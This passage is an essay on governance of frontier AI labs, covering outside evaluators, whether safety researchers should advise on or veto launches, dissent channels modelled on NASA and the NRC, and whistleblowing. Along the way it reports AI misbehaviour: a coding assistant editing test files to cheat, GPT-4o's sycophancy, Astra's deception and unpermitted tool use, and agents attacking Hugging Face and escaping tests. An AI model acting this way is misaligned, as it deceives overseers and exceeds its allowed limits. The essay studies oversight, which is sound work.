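All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot make its examiners leave. METR's investigators acknowledged that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some of their choices in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) contains a similar admission about an earlier project with several companies, in which METR offered participants a "silent exit", contested relatively few redactions and sometimes held back unflattering claims.

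Dickins faced the same temptation, since an adviser who needs the chief's goodwill has a reason to spare his feelings. METR at least disclosed the pressure, and has also published criticism. In May 2026 it concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR its desks five months later. One case proves little, but the criticism evidently did not end the relationship.

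Money can divide an evaluator's loyalty more directly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the developer they examine and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one partner, so it may meet Anthropic's requirements. But a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with significant other business with a developer should do this job, and they were right, because a consultancy that sells a company's products has a reason to find them safe.

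Evaluators who work for several developers depend less on any one of them, but each developer then worries about leaks. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR for this reason, though it says it may share details when a question requires them. METR also keeps the six apart from its other staff, who cannot see their work even if they too have projects with Anthropic. The risk is real, and Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

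Outsiders also know less about the company. Harris distrusted scientists on short attachments, and his objection has some force against a six-week project, since outsiders will spend much of that time learning where things are. It applies less to METR's six-person team at Anthropic, if its members stay for years. The American anti-submarine analysts are an encouraging precedent. They belonged to the Navy Department but also served the Army Air Forces, which cooperated with them at least as well as the navy did.

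Even experienced outsiders need an insider to tell them which logs exist and what an odd label means. Korbak did this for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ, Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the incident, wrote that OpenAI told him when it dismissed him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI disputes both men's accounts, but whoever is right, the two insiders lost their jobs and METR's investigators did not.

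## Advising on a launch without deciding it

Suppose Ruth's finding does reach the chief executive. The report on Thursday night describes the forty runs in which the coding assistant cheated, and the launch is still due on Friday. The company could treat the report as advice and leave the decision with the chief executive, or it could let Ruth or the head of safety block the launch until engineers have fixed the fault. The choice matters beyond this launch because it affects what researchers write and what their colleagues tell them.

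### The case for advice and the case for a veto

An adviser has no approval to trade. If Ruth could block the launch, the product team would bargain with her. They might ask whether she would approve the assistant with an extra filter, for only half the customers, or if her report said "reliability issue" instead of "cheating". Some of these changes would be useful engineering, but the wording of her finding would become part of the deal.

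Approving a launch would also give the researcher a stake in it. If customers reported broken code three weeks later, she would have to look for her own mistake, whereas an adviser who had only described the risk beforehand could investigate freely. She would have a reason to block launches too often, because she would be blamed if a model she approved did harm, but nobody could show that a model she blocked would have been safe. Engineers would have more reason to withhold awkward logs from someone who could stop their project.

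Executives can ignore an adviser even when the adviser's figures are good, as the dispute over the Bay of Biscay showed. Once a company has announced a launch date, ignoring a warning has no immediate consequences, and the predicted harm may never happen.

A veto also changes what happens when the evidence is incomplete. If Ruth hasn't had time to finish her tests, a company that only takes her advice will launch unless she has already found something bad, while one that needs her approval will wait. Product managers who need her signature also have a good reason to consult her months earlier, while the product is still easy to change.

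### Blackett's rules of 1950

Blackett firmly believed that analysts should advise executives and leave the decisions to them. In a 1950 article for the first issue of the Operational Research Quarterly, he set out rules for this work. Analysts should not hold executive office, should recommend only what they would do in the executive's place, and should not trouble a busy executive with academic doubts.

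Barring analysts from holding office protects their time and independence, for the same reasons that apply to Ruth. It is easy to propose a risk that somebody else will run, so the rule about recommendations makes analysts think about what happens if they are wrong, as Blackett did when he asked himself what size of convoy he would want his own children to sail in.

The rule about doubts suited the decisions he knew. A busy commander did not need to hear that the sample was small if the best guess was still to set the depth charges shallow, because the crews could change the setting back if the guess was wrong. But some of the dangers AI companies face are unlikely, very large and hard to undo, and for those the doubt may be the most important part of the report.

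Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the assistant will damage customers' software at a cost of $1 billion. A month's delay would remove the danger and cost the company $20 million. The expected loss from launching now is $50 million, so waiting is the better choice. It would be better at any chance above 2 per cent ($20 million divided by $1 billion). If Ruth reports only that the assistant is probably safe, her report will be true but will badly mislead the chief executive.

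Blackett's rule about recommendations partly justifies the rule about doubts. Ruth would wait if the decision were hers, so she should recommend waiting, and that advice already reflects her doubt. But a chief executive who reads only "wait" cannot adjust the advice when the facts change. If the finance department then finds that the delay would cost $80 million, the break-even chance rises to 8 per cent. Ruth put the chance at 5 per cent, so launching is now the better choice by her own estimate, but the chief executive needs that estimate to see this. If Ruth cannot tell whether the chance is 1 per cent or 10, she should say that too, because it is a reason to run a few more days of tests.

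Researchers can follow Blackett and keep a doubt to themselves when it would not change the decision, but they should report it when it might. They should ignore another of his maxims, that the analyst's job "is to improve matters if he can, and if he cannot, to say nothing", because a researcher may find a danger that nobody yet knows how to fix. A company can always respond to such a danger by not launching, whereas a command at war had to keep flying.

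### What an executive can learn from a biased adviser

An adviser's influence depends on whether the executive believes the advice. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of an expert who knows something a decision-maker does not, wants a slightly different outcome, and makes claims the decision-maker cannot check.

In a simple example, a model may need anything from 0 to 100 days of safety work before launch, with every length equally likely. The researcher knows which delay would suit the chief executive best, but is more cautious and would prefer five days more. This difference is a bias, b, of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each measures loss as the square of the distance from their own preferred delay, so a delay that is ten days off is four times as bad as one that is five days off.

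Exact figures for a launch delay are useless when the researcher is more cautious than the chief executive. If the chief executive believed them, a researcher who knew that the right delay was 40 days would say 45. Knowing this, the chief executive would subtract five, so the researcher would have to say 50 to get 45, and so on. Rough categories can work, because moving a case from "moderate" to "serious" may lead to a longer delay than even the researcher wants.

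The categories hold only if a researcher whose case falls exactly on a border has no preference between the two categories. The chief executive responds to each category with the delay at its midpoint. Each category must therefore be 4b wider than the one below it, which is 20 days in the example. With three categories, the widths are about 13, 33 and 53 days, and the chief executive allows about 7, 30 and 73 days of work.

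If there are N categories and the narrowest has width w on the scale from 0 to 1, the widths add up to:

Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since w must be greater than zero, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1. The adviser can convey at most N distinct messages, where N is the largest whole number that meets this condition. The table gives this maximum for three sizes of bias. It also gives the typical error (the root mean square), which measures how far the resulting delay is from the one the chief executive would want with full knowledge.

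| Extra delay the researcher wants | Bias b | Most messages the researcher can convey | Typical error if the chief executive decides on this advice | Typical error if the researcher sets the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.01 | 7 | 5.7 days | 1 day |
| 5 days | 0.05 | 3 | 12.6 days | 5 days |
| 25 days | 0.25 | 1 | 28.9 days | 25 days |

If the researcher has only one message to send, the chief executive learns nothing from it, because the researcher would send it whatever the danger. A choice of three messages cuts the typical error from 29 days to under 13, but the error is largest for the most serious dangers. A fault that needs 95 days of work gets only 73, because the chief executive cannot distinguish it from one that needs 50.

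A manager who wants to launch five days earlier than the chief executive does would produce the reverse pattern. His mildest category would cover everything from 0 to 53 days, so the chief executive would learn very little from his report of a minor problem.

This is why shared aims matter. At Coastal Command the bias was close to zero, so the command could take Blackett's numbers largely as he gave them. A company can reduce the bias a little, for instance by not tying anyone's bonus to the launch date, but cannot remove it.

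The last column of the table supports giving researchers real power. In every row, the chief executive would do better to let the researcher set the delay, even though it would be a few days too long. The economist Wouter Dessein argued in 2002 that when two people want nearly the same thing and one knows much more, handing over the decision can beat asking for advice. But the model assumes that the researcher knows the right answer, when the chief executive also has information that the researcher lacks, such as how much a delay would cost. A veto is also cruder than the power to set the date, because its holder can only say no.

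### Evidence the executive can check

Crawford and Sobel's limit does not apply if the adviser can show proof. If Ruth can attach the forty transcripts, an engineer can confirm in an afternoon that the assistant edited the test files, and the chief executive does not have to take her word that the problem is serious.

When evidence can be verified, withholding it is also informative, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981. Suppose a manager wants to launch and has a complete log that he can withhold but not forge. If the log is spotless, he will show it. The chief executive will therefore assume that any log he withholds has a fault, so a manager whose log has one small fault will want to show it too, to avoid suspicion of worse. The same reasoning applies to the next-cleanest log, and so on, until only a manager with the worst possible log gains nothing by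 showing it.

The argument fails if the chief executive does not know what information the adviser had, as when Ruth reported no cheating without having seen the training logs. Access therefore makes candour easier to enforce, because if everyone knows that safety researchers can open every training log, someone will ask why a report leaves the logs out.

Some warnings come with little evidence that others can check. A researcher who has read thousands of transcripts may believe that the next model will learn to deceive its testers, but have no document that proves it. Advice is most limited when it rests on judgements like this, so in theory a veto adds most in these cases. Other people will also find a veto hardest to accept here, because the researcher cannot show them why the launch has to wait.

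### Who decides at three developers

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and can recommend a launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may accept the remaining risk. Executives appoint the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision.

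OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. This is fair to ask of a colleague, but it makes advisers somewhat less useful, because they should be able to describe a danger before anyone negotiates the remedy.

The strongest check lies with the board's Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, under the computer scientist Zico Kolter, it gave the members a role in overseeing launches, including authority to delay one. But they learn about the safety tests from executives' briefings, and a launch goes ahead unless the committee intervenes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, keeps this arrangement and refers readers to the earlier document for details. It adds a role for the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, who oversee the most serious risks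 for EU purposes.

A written rule can also work as a veto. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted one large run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements.

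The rule may have helped, though the attack gave OpenAI enough reason to pause. A company bound by such a rule can also rewrite it. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was doing so in August, partly because its models were reaching thresholds it had first outlined in 2023.

Some newer procedures come closer to a veto. OpenAI introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that Astra had to pass before staff could use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the principle, requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. How strong these checks are depends on who can waive a failed result, but OpenAI wrote only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the determinations.

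Anthropic once promised in writing to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in version 3.0 of its safety framework, released on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that the world might end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others went on. That may be true, but a researcher who proves that a model is dangerous can no longer point to a rule that obliges the company to stop.

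In place of the rule, Anthropic publishes risk reports explaining why it went ahead. These cover overall risk and marginal risk, which is the risk its own model adds to that already posed by other companies' models. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, points out that Anthropic can declare the industry's total risk unacceptable in these reports and still proceed. If its case for proceeding rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. This gives each of them a veto when Anthropic relies on the argument that a company in a race finds most tempting. In version 3.2, dated 29 April, Anthropic let the Trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and gave it a say over who conducts them.

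Google DeepMind requires a safety case for models with dangerous capabilities (Google DeepMind, 2025). A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. A model can go on general release only if the "appropriate corporate governance body" approves it. Since September 2025, the company has also required safety case reviews before large-scale use by its own staff (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to Google (2026), DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases.

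Whether this gives safety researchers any power depends on who sits on the forum and whether one objection is enough. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gained a governance section in April, but the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

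| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board |
| Anthropic | Staff who assess risks and write the reports | Executives; the board and the Trust must also approve if the case rests partly on marginal risk | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Teams that write the safety case | The Launch Review forum, for model releases | Google's leadership and Alphabet's board, in principle |

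None of these developers has publicly given its safety researchers, as a group, the power to block a launch. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and found that companies lagged furthest behind their industry's best practice in governance. The median company scored 20 per cent, while a company that copied the best existing commitment on every point would have scored 75 per cent. Most companies had no executive whose main job was risk.

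### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because the model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with almost anything they said, including when they were angry or about to do something rash.

OpenAI published a candid account the following week. It had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal in training, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers than to the testers' impression and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

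The decision-makers considered the testers' advice and overruled it. The advisory process worked as designed, and the outcome was still bad. The testers had no proof, and most of their unease was about the model's tone. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The favourable numbers came partly from users, who were unlikely to mark a model down for agreeing with them. If the testers had followed Blackett's rule and kept their vague doubts to themselves, OpenAI would have had no warning.

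With a veto, the testers could have stopped the update, though they would probably have stopped some harmless ones too. OpenAI compromised by promising to treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was an expert's impression and the user figures looked good. It also started building tests for sycophancy so that testers could support their impressions with measurements.

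### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it announced that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of a task and telling the user what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Astra had behaved more deceptively in tests than the previous model.

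The results were mixed, because Astra was also better at finishing long jobs where earlier models gave up. But according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it would carry on without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools when that was unsafe. Jain said it was hard to make a model keep going despite obstacles and still respect limits. A product manager could have presented the same results as a success with a known issue.

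This time the warning prevailed. Executives could check the evidence, whereas with GPT-4o they would have had to trust an impression. A tester can compare a log of the model's actions with the model's own summary, count the mismatches, and do the same for the previous model.

But the circumstances had also changed. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and by late September OpenAI had paused training on some of its most advanced models. Altman had publicly endorsed a slower pace. Another incident caused by a newly released model would have harmed OpenAI far more than one in 2025, so its executives and safety staff had unusually similar interests. It is hard to say how much of the decision was due to the tests and how much to the timing. It is also unclear from outside whether anyone at OpenAI argued for releasing Astra.

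OpenAI's safety bar applies mainly to models it releases to the public. Jain said that the company wants its models to be safe wherever people use them, but that the bar is "extremely high" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. But OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face. A researcher who can influence only the public launch would have had no say over the tests in which those models escaped.

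Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for scrapping the model but thought it negligent to leave such decisions to a private company. Some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and he expected developers that were behind to be less careful. He wanted governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them. One reader replied that only OpenAI could decide, since it had made the model. Jackson's position is stronger, at least for models whose failures would hurt people who never agreed to use them. But a regulator would still need to learn what the company's own testers had found, so the quality of internal advice would matter just as much.

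### NASA's technical authority

NASA has worked with something close to a safety veto for more than twenty years. On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the damage while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

The board that investigated the accident found that the shuttle's managers controlled its schedule, budget and technical requirements, and could let it fly without meeting those requirements. They had granted more than 3,000 of these waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The board recommended that an independent technical authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule, control the requirements and decide on every waiver.

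NASA set up the authority under its chief engineer and by about 2006 had moved much of the work to engineering departments at its centres. It now has separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. A project manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs the relevant authority's agreement. If they disagree, each can take the dispute up a separate chain of command, as far as NASA's administrator. If the departure would put human life at risk, the authority must find the case for it technically sound, the people who will take the risk must consent, and the manager must formally accept the risk.

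This veto covers only whether a vehicle meets its requirements and whether a particular exception is acceptable, so its holders rarely have to argue about whether the mission is worthwhile. An AI developer could copy this by letting its head of safety set the tests and pass marks, and requiring executives to get a written exception before launching a model that failed.

The veto is not absolute either. In June 2006, at the review before Discovery's next flight, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the launch because more foam might come off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not press their objections further, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could have taken refuge on the International Space Station. Discovery flew in July and landed safely. Griffin may have been right or lucky, but he had to overrule them openly, so everyone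 knew the decision was his. If a company's head of research can soften a finding before it reaches the chief executive, the chief executive may overrule a researcher without knowing it.

The authority's record is good, but it is limited evidence that the authority made the shuttle safer. The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, and no crew died. Before that, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three. On the first of the 22 flights, in 2005, a large piece of foam came off the tank despite the new precautions, but it missed the orbiter.

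In August 2024 NASA's managers and technical authorities reviewed Boeing's Starliner capsule, which had had thruster trouble while taking two astronauts to the space station. Boeing believed the capsule could bring them home safely. NASA was not convinced and sent it back empty, and it landed safely. The astronauts stayed in orbit until the following March, and NASA will never know whether keeping them there saved their lives.

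NASA could at least ask for the consent of the astronauts, who knew the vehicle and could refuse to fly. A frontier model might harm many people who will never use it, and no developer can collect their consent before a launch.

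## Dissent inside the company and publication outside it

People outside a company cannot consent to a launch, but they could at least learn what its safety researchers think of the risk. For that, researchers must be able to object inside the company and get an answer, and then be free to tell someone outside it. Harold Larnder, who headed Coastal Command's operational research section, allowed his scientists almost unlimited criticism inside the command but almost none outside it. He set out this policy in a memorandum of 9 June 1943, which the RAF reprinted in its history.

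### Larnder's exchange

Larnder let his staff criticise freely in drafts for the command, but he also required them to be fair. Senior officers received each critical report together with comments from the branches it dealt with. He expected the scientists to have already consulted those branches and covered each point so well that the branches had little to add.

Reports for outsiders went through a slower process. The scientists sent their draft to the branch most concerned and asked it to write a covering letter. Once both sides had agreed on the wording, the papers went to the commander-in-chief or, in his absence, to his senior air staff officer, and nobody made copies until he approved. If the branch did not back the findings in its letter, Larnder thought the scientists had failed, because they had not convinced their own command.

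Larnder gave the example of an investigation that finds the best way to use a piece of equipment, and also finds that Coastal Command has consistently used it poorly. Other commands should hear about the method, but he thought it would do no good to tell them about the failing. The scientists should therefore rewrite the report until nobody could infer the failing from it.

This was a reasonable exchange in wartime. The commander read the full version and wanted to fix the fault, and the other commands got what they needed. Merchant seamen, who also suffered when aircrews used their equipment badly, never saw the reports, but they could have done little with them.

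An AI company could easily adopt the same rule. Suppose Ruth works out a better way to detect cheating, and also finds that the coding assistant has been breaking customers' code for three months. The company would happily publish the detection method, and other developers would benefit. But customers need the second finding so they can check their code or stop using the product. The company may also profit from their ignorance, whereas Coastal Command never profited from the ignorance of the seamen.

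A company can fairly ask researchers to keep quiet about how its models work, at least for a while, but it shouldn't ask them to keep quiet about dangers to other people. If the details would help an attacker, the company can publish the conclusion and give the full report to a regulator or an embedded evaluator. If researchers accept limits on what they say outside the company, they need a more dependable way to be heard inside it than a custom that the next leader might drop.

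### A dissent channel step by step

A dissent channel is a set procedure through which an employee can contest a decision and must receive an answer. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that must resolve it. She recommends the second kind for a possible US government AI project because it suits technical disputes, and her main model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

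The NRC licenses and inspects American nuclear power stations. Its staff can take any concern to any manager, formally refuse to agree to a document while it is still a draft, and file a Differing Professional Opinion once the agency has settled its position. The table gives the current rules, from NRC (2023).

| Step | The NRC's rule |
|---|---|
| Filing | A written form covering the disputed position, the objection, what could happen if the agency ignores it, and the alternatives |
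| Anonymity | A manager can file for an employee and keep the name private; wholly anonymous reports go elsewhere |
| Panel | Experts who are independent of the disputed issue |
| Deadline | A goal of 135 business days for a decision |
| Answer | A senior official decides and explains why |
| Appeal | To the head of staff or the commissioners, with a goal of 77 business days |
| Retaliation | Forbidden; the inspector general can investigate |

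Employees normally have to discuss the problem with their managers before filing. The programme's manager then screens the form within ten business days, and may bring the two sides together to try to settle the matter quickly. Employees get working time to prepare their case, and they can name experts they would like on the panel. They must carry out the agency's final decision even if they still disagree.

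The surrogate, a manager who files on an employee's behalf, carries messages between the employee and the panel. This works better than an unsigned note because the panel can ask questions. It protects the employee less when few people could know the facts. If only Ruth has read the forty runs in which the assistant cheated, her own manager will know at once who complained. On a small team, she needs protection from reprisals more than anonymity.

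The panel, usually three people, writes a report with recommendations, but a senior official makes the decision. That official may well run the office that took the disputed position. An AI company could do better by having someone outside the project decide. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing the panel from an internal audit team, but few companies have one that covers AI risk. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of twelve safety frameworks did not involve internal auditors.

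The channel's biggest weakness is that it is slow. The goal of 135 business days comes to 27 weeks, and an appeal adds 15 more, by which time a frontier developer may have released two more models. The process can be too slow even for nuclear disputes. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where an emergency generator exploded during a test. The plant's licence let the reactor run for up to ten days without the generator. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, the NRC agreed, and staff filed formal objections. Under the present goals, a panel could take three times as long as the 62 days in dispute.

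The NRC has a faster route for objections that seem to involve an immediate danger to the public, in which the programme's manager alerts senior managers and the commissioners. Hastings-Woodhouse goes further for AI and would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord. Keeping the run halted would require approval from increasingly senior people, and eventually from the board. She concedes that a saboteur could abuse this power, but an hour's pause does little harm compared with the danger she has in mind.

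A less drastic rule would suit most disputes over launches. The company would give a dissenting researcher a written answer before the launch, even if only a page long, and the panel would do its full review afterwards. If the panel upheld the objection, the company could still withdraw the model or change its tests for the next one. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) similarly urges the NRC to match its effort on each case to the case's importance for safety, and to find more ways of settling disputes without escalation.

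### How many people use it

NRC (2014) counted 28 Differing Professional Opinions in ten years at an agency that then employed nearly 4,000 people. The agency had issued 24 decisions, and one employee had withdrawn an opinion. Such a low number could mean that managers settle most disputes informally, or that staff are afraid to file.

Staff who file dissents sometimes win. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*, a critic of the NRC describes two panels that sided with dissenting employees. In one case, the employees said the agency had wrongly dismissed safety concerns at the Columbia plant. In the other, an inspector's colleague argued that it had penalised the Cooper plant in Nebraska for things that broke no rule. A good dissent channel can therefore correct excessive caution as well as carelessness, which should make it easier for an AI company's product managers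 to accept.

Some NRC staff have long feared using the process. In a 1994 survey, 40 per cent of staff found the climate for filing unfavourable and 25 per cent found it favourable, and some called filing "suicidal to your career". The agency's inspector general later reported the same fear in *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, and found that cases could take years.

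The agency's own study of reprisals, released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), shows improvement since then. The share of staff who thought it safe to speak up rose from 45 per cent in 1998 to 77 per cent in 2015, though it hardly changed after 2009. In 2015 about 62 per cent were willing to use the formal processes and 15 per cent were not. Of those unwilling, 82 per cent feared the consequences, or about one in eight of all employees. The agency didn't ask undecided staff what put them off, so the true share deterred by fear may be higher.

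Staff who have objected are best placed to say how objectors are treated, but there are few of them. In a survey of NRC staff who had made formal objections, a quarter said that supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them, and only 32 per cent said the agency had fully considered their views, according to Government Executive (2014). The NRC's later study also surveyed people who had filed objections, but the agency blacked out those results before releasing the study because percentages from such a small group might identify somebody. A survey of one AI company's safety team would have the same problem.

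The NRC's reprisal study found that the data did not conclusively show widespread reprisal. Lochbaum (2018) took a harsher view in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. He pointed out that the study's author, Renee Pedersen, had run the agency's dissent programmes for many years. She therefore knew the programmes unusually well but also had a reason to defend them. She still reported that fear of reprisal might be keeping people silent. Congress later required the agency to explain how it had responded, which it did in its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*.

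A ban on retaliation needs somebody to check that managers obey it. In 2010 the inspector general looked into complaints from staff who had refused to endorse draft documents. Several had received lower performance ratings immediately afterwards, but the inspector general could not show that their refusal was the cause.

Statistics will rarely settle whether a company retaliated against employees who filed objections. Suppose one employee in ten gets a lower rating in an ordinary year. Among ten people who filed objections, three or more would get a lower rating by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so even three cases are weak evidence of retaliation. The reviewer has to look at each decision and check whether the manager recorded any complaint about the person's work before the objection, and whether colleagues with similar results kept their ratings. A company should repeat these checks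 after one and two years, because a manager can wait a few months before passing somebody over for promotion.

### Channels at three developers

Stelling and colleagues also scored the safety frameworks for "speak-up culture", meaning clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to a culture in which employees report breaches. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, scored 90 per cent. Microsoft and xAI scored 75 per cent, OpenAI 25 and Nvidia 10, while the other six, including Google DeepMind and Meta, scored zero. The criterion counted for less than 1 per cent of a company's total score, so ignoring it would barely affect its ranking.

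The scores leave out policies that some of these companies have outside their safety frameworks. OpenAI published a general policy on raising concerns in 2024, and in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that no other developer it graded had published its full whistleblowing policy. Google's code of conduct covers all its staff, including DeepMind's.

| Developer | Where the channel appears | Who receives a complaint | What the company promises |
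|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | General policy on raising concerns, to which the safety framework refers | Managers, company staff or an anonymous hotline | To investigate and to correct breaches it confirms; the general policy forbids retaliation |
| Anthropic | Safety framework, as scored by Stelling and colleagues | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or board members if the report concerns that officer | Anonymity and protection from retaliation |
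| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct; nothing in the safety framework | Managers, company staff or a helpline | No retaliation |

Anthropic's channel is the most specific, although Stelling and colleagues seem to have scored it before the company rewrote its framework in February 2026. Its weakness is that, in the version they scored, the Responsible Scaling Officer both received complaints and approved decisions to train or launch models, so an employee might be complaining about a decision to the person who had approved it. The employee could go to the board instead, but only if they were prepared to accuse the officer.

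All three channels deal mainly with breaches of a rule, but a safety researcher's complaint will often not involve one. Ruth may think that the coding assistant is too dangerous to launch even though it passed every test the framework requires. Nobody has broken a rule, so an investigator can truthfully report no violation and close the case. Her objection would qualify under the NRC's process, which is for disagreements with settled decisions. None of the three developers appears to have published a channel that provides an independent panel, a deadline and an appeal for such disputes.

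Staff may not trust a written policy that scores well. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), an advocacy group, found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI and technology companies took concerns to journalists anonymously. Six involved OpenAI and five involved xAI, which had scored 75 per cent. AIWI worked from public sources and did not ask the companies for comment. Companies that reporters follow closely will also produce more leaks. Still, five cases in a year suggest that some of xAI's staff did not expect its internal channels to help.

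### Aschenbrenner's memorandum

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company dismissed him in April 2024. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in 2023 he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or its main technical secrets. He said colleagues and some leaders called the memo helpful. A few weeks later, after a serious security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. By his account, the company's leaders were angry that he had gone to the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning.

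OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking. He said the leak was a brainstorming paper on safety and security that he had shown to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive, as people at OpenAI often did. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him the memorandum was the reason it dismissed him rather than warning him again.

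An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with much of what he had since said about its security. She added that OpenAI had dealt with the incident the newspaper asked about, and told the board about it, before he joined, so the two sides may have been referring to different incidents.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right, but a dissent channel would have narrowed the dispute considerably. If employees had had a written right to send security concerns to the board, the company would have breached it by warning someone for doing so. The question of the outside researchers is separate, because an employee who has filed a complaint can still mishandle confidential information. For, say, two years after an employee formally objects, the company could let a board committee decide such cases after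 considering the employee's reply. The same rule might have helped the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.

### Review before publication

Employees who want to publish research usually need the company's permission, as Larnder's scientists did. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. According to current and former researchers, papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic now had to wait six months, and authors had to persuade more people to let them publish. One researcher said that DeepMind had stopped a paper that compared Google's Gemini model unfavourably with a rival. DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year, and a person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

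Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. According to Wired, he told colleagues in a parting message that it had become hard to publish good research, and that his team felt a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Other sources told the magazine that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous and said its scope had widened.

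AIWI lists the episode among its anonymous cases and says that OpenAI suppressed research on negative economic effects, but the public evidence supports a weaker claim. Cunningham said the company had changed what it wanted from his team, and he did not identify a finished paper that OpenAI had refused to release. Still, a company that loses interest in unwelcome results has little need to suppress them, because its researchers soon learn which projects will get approval.

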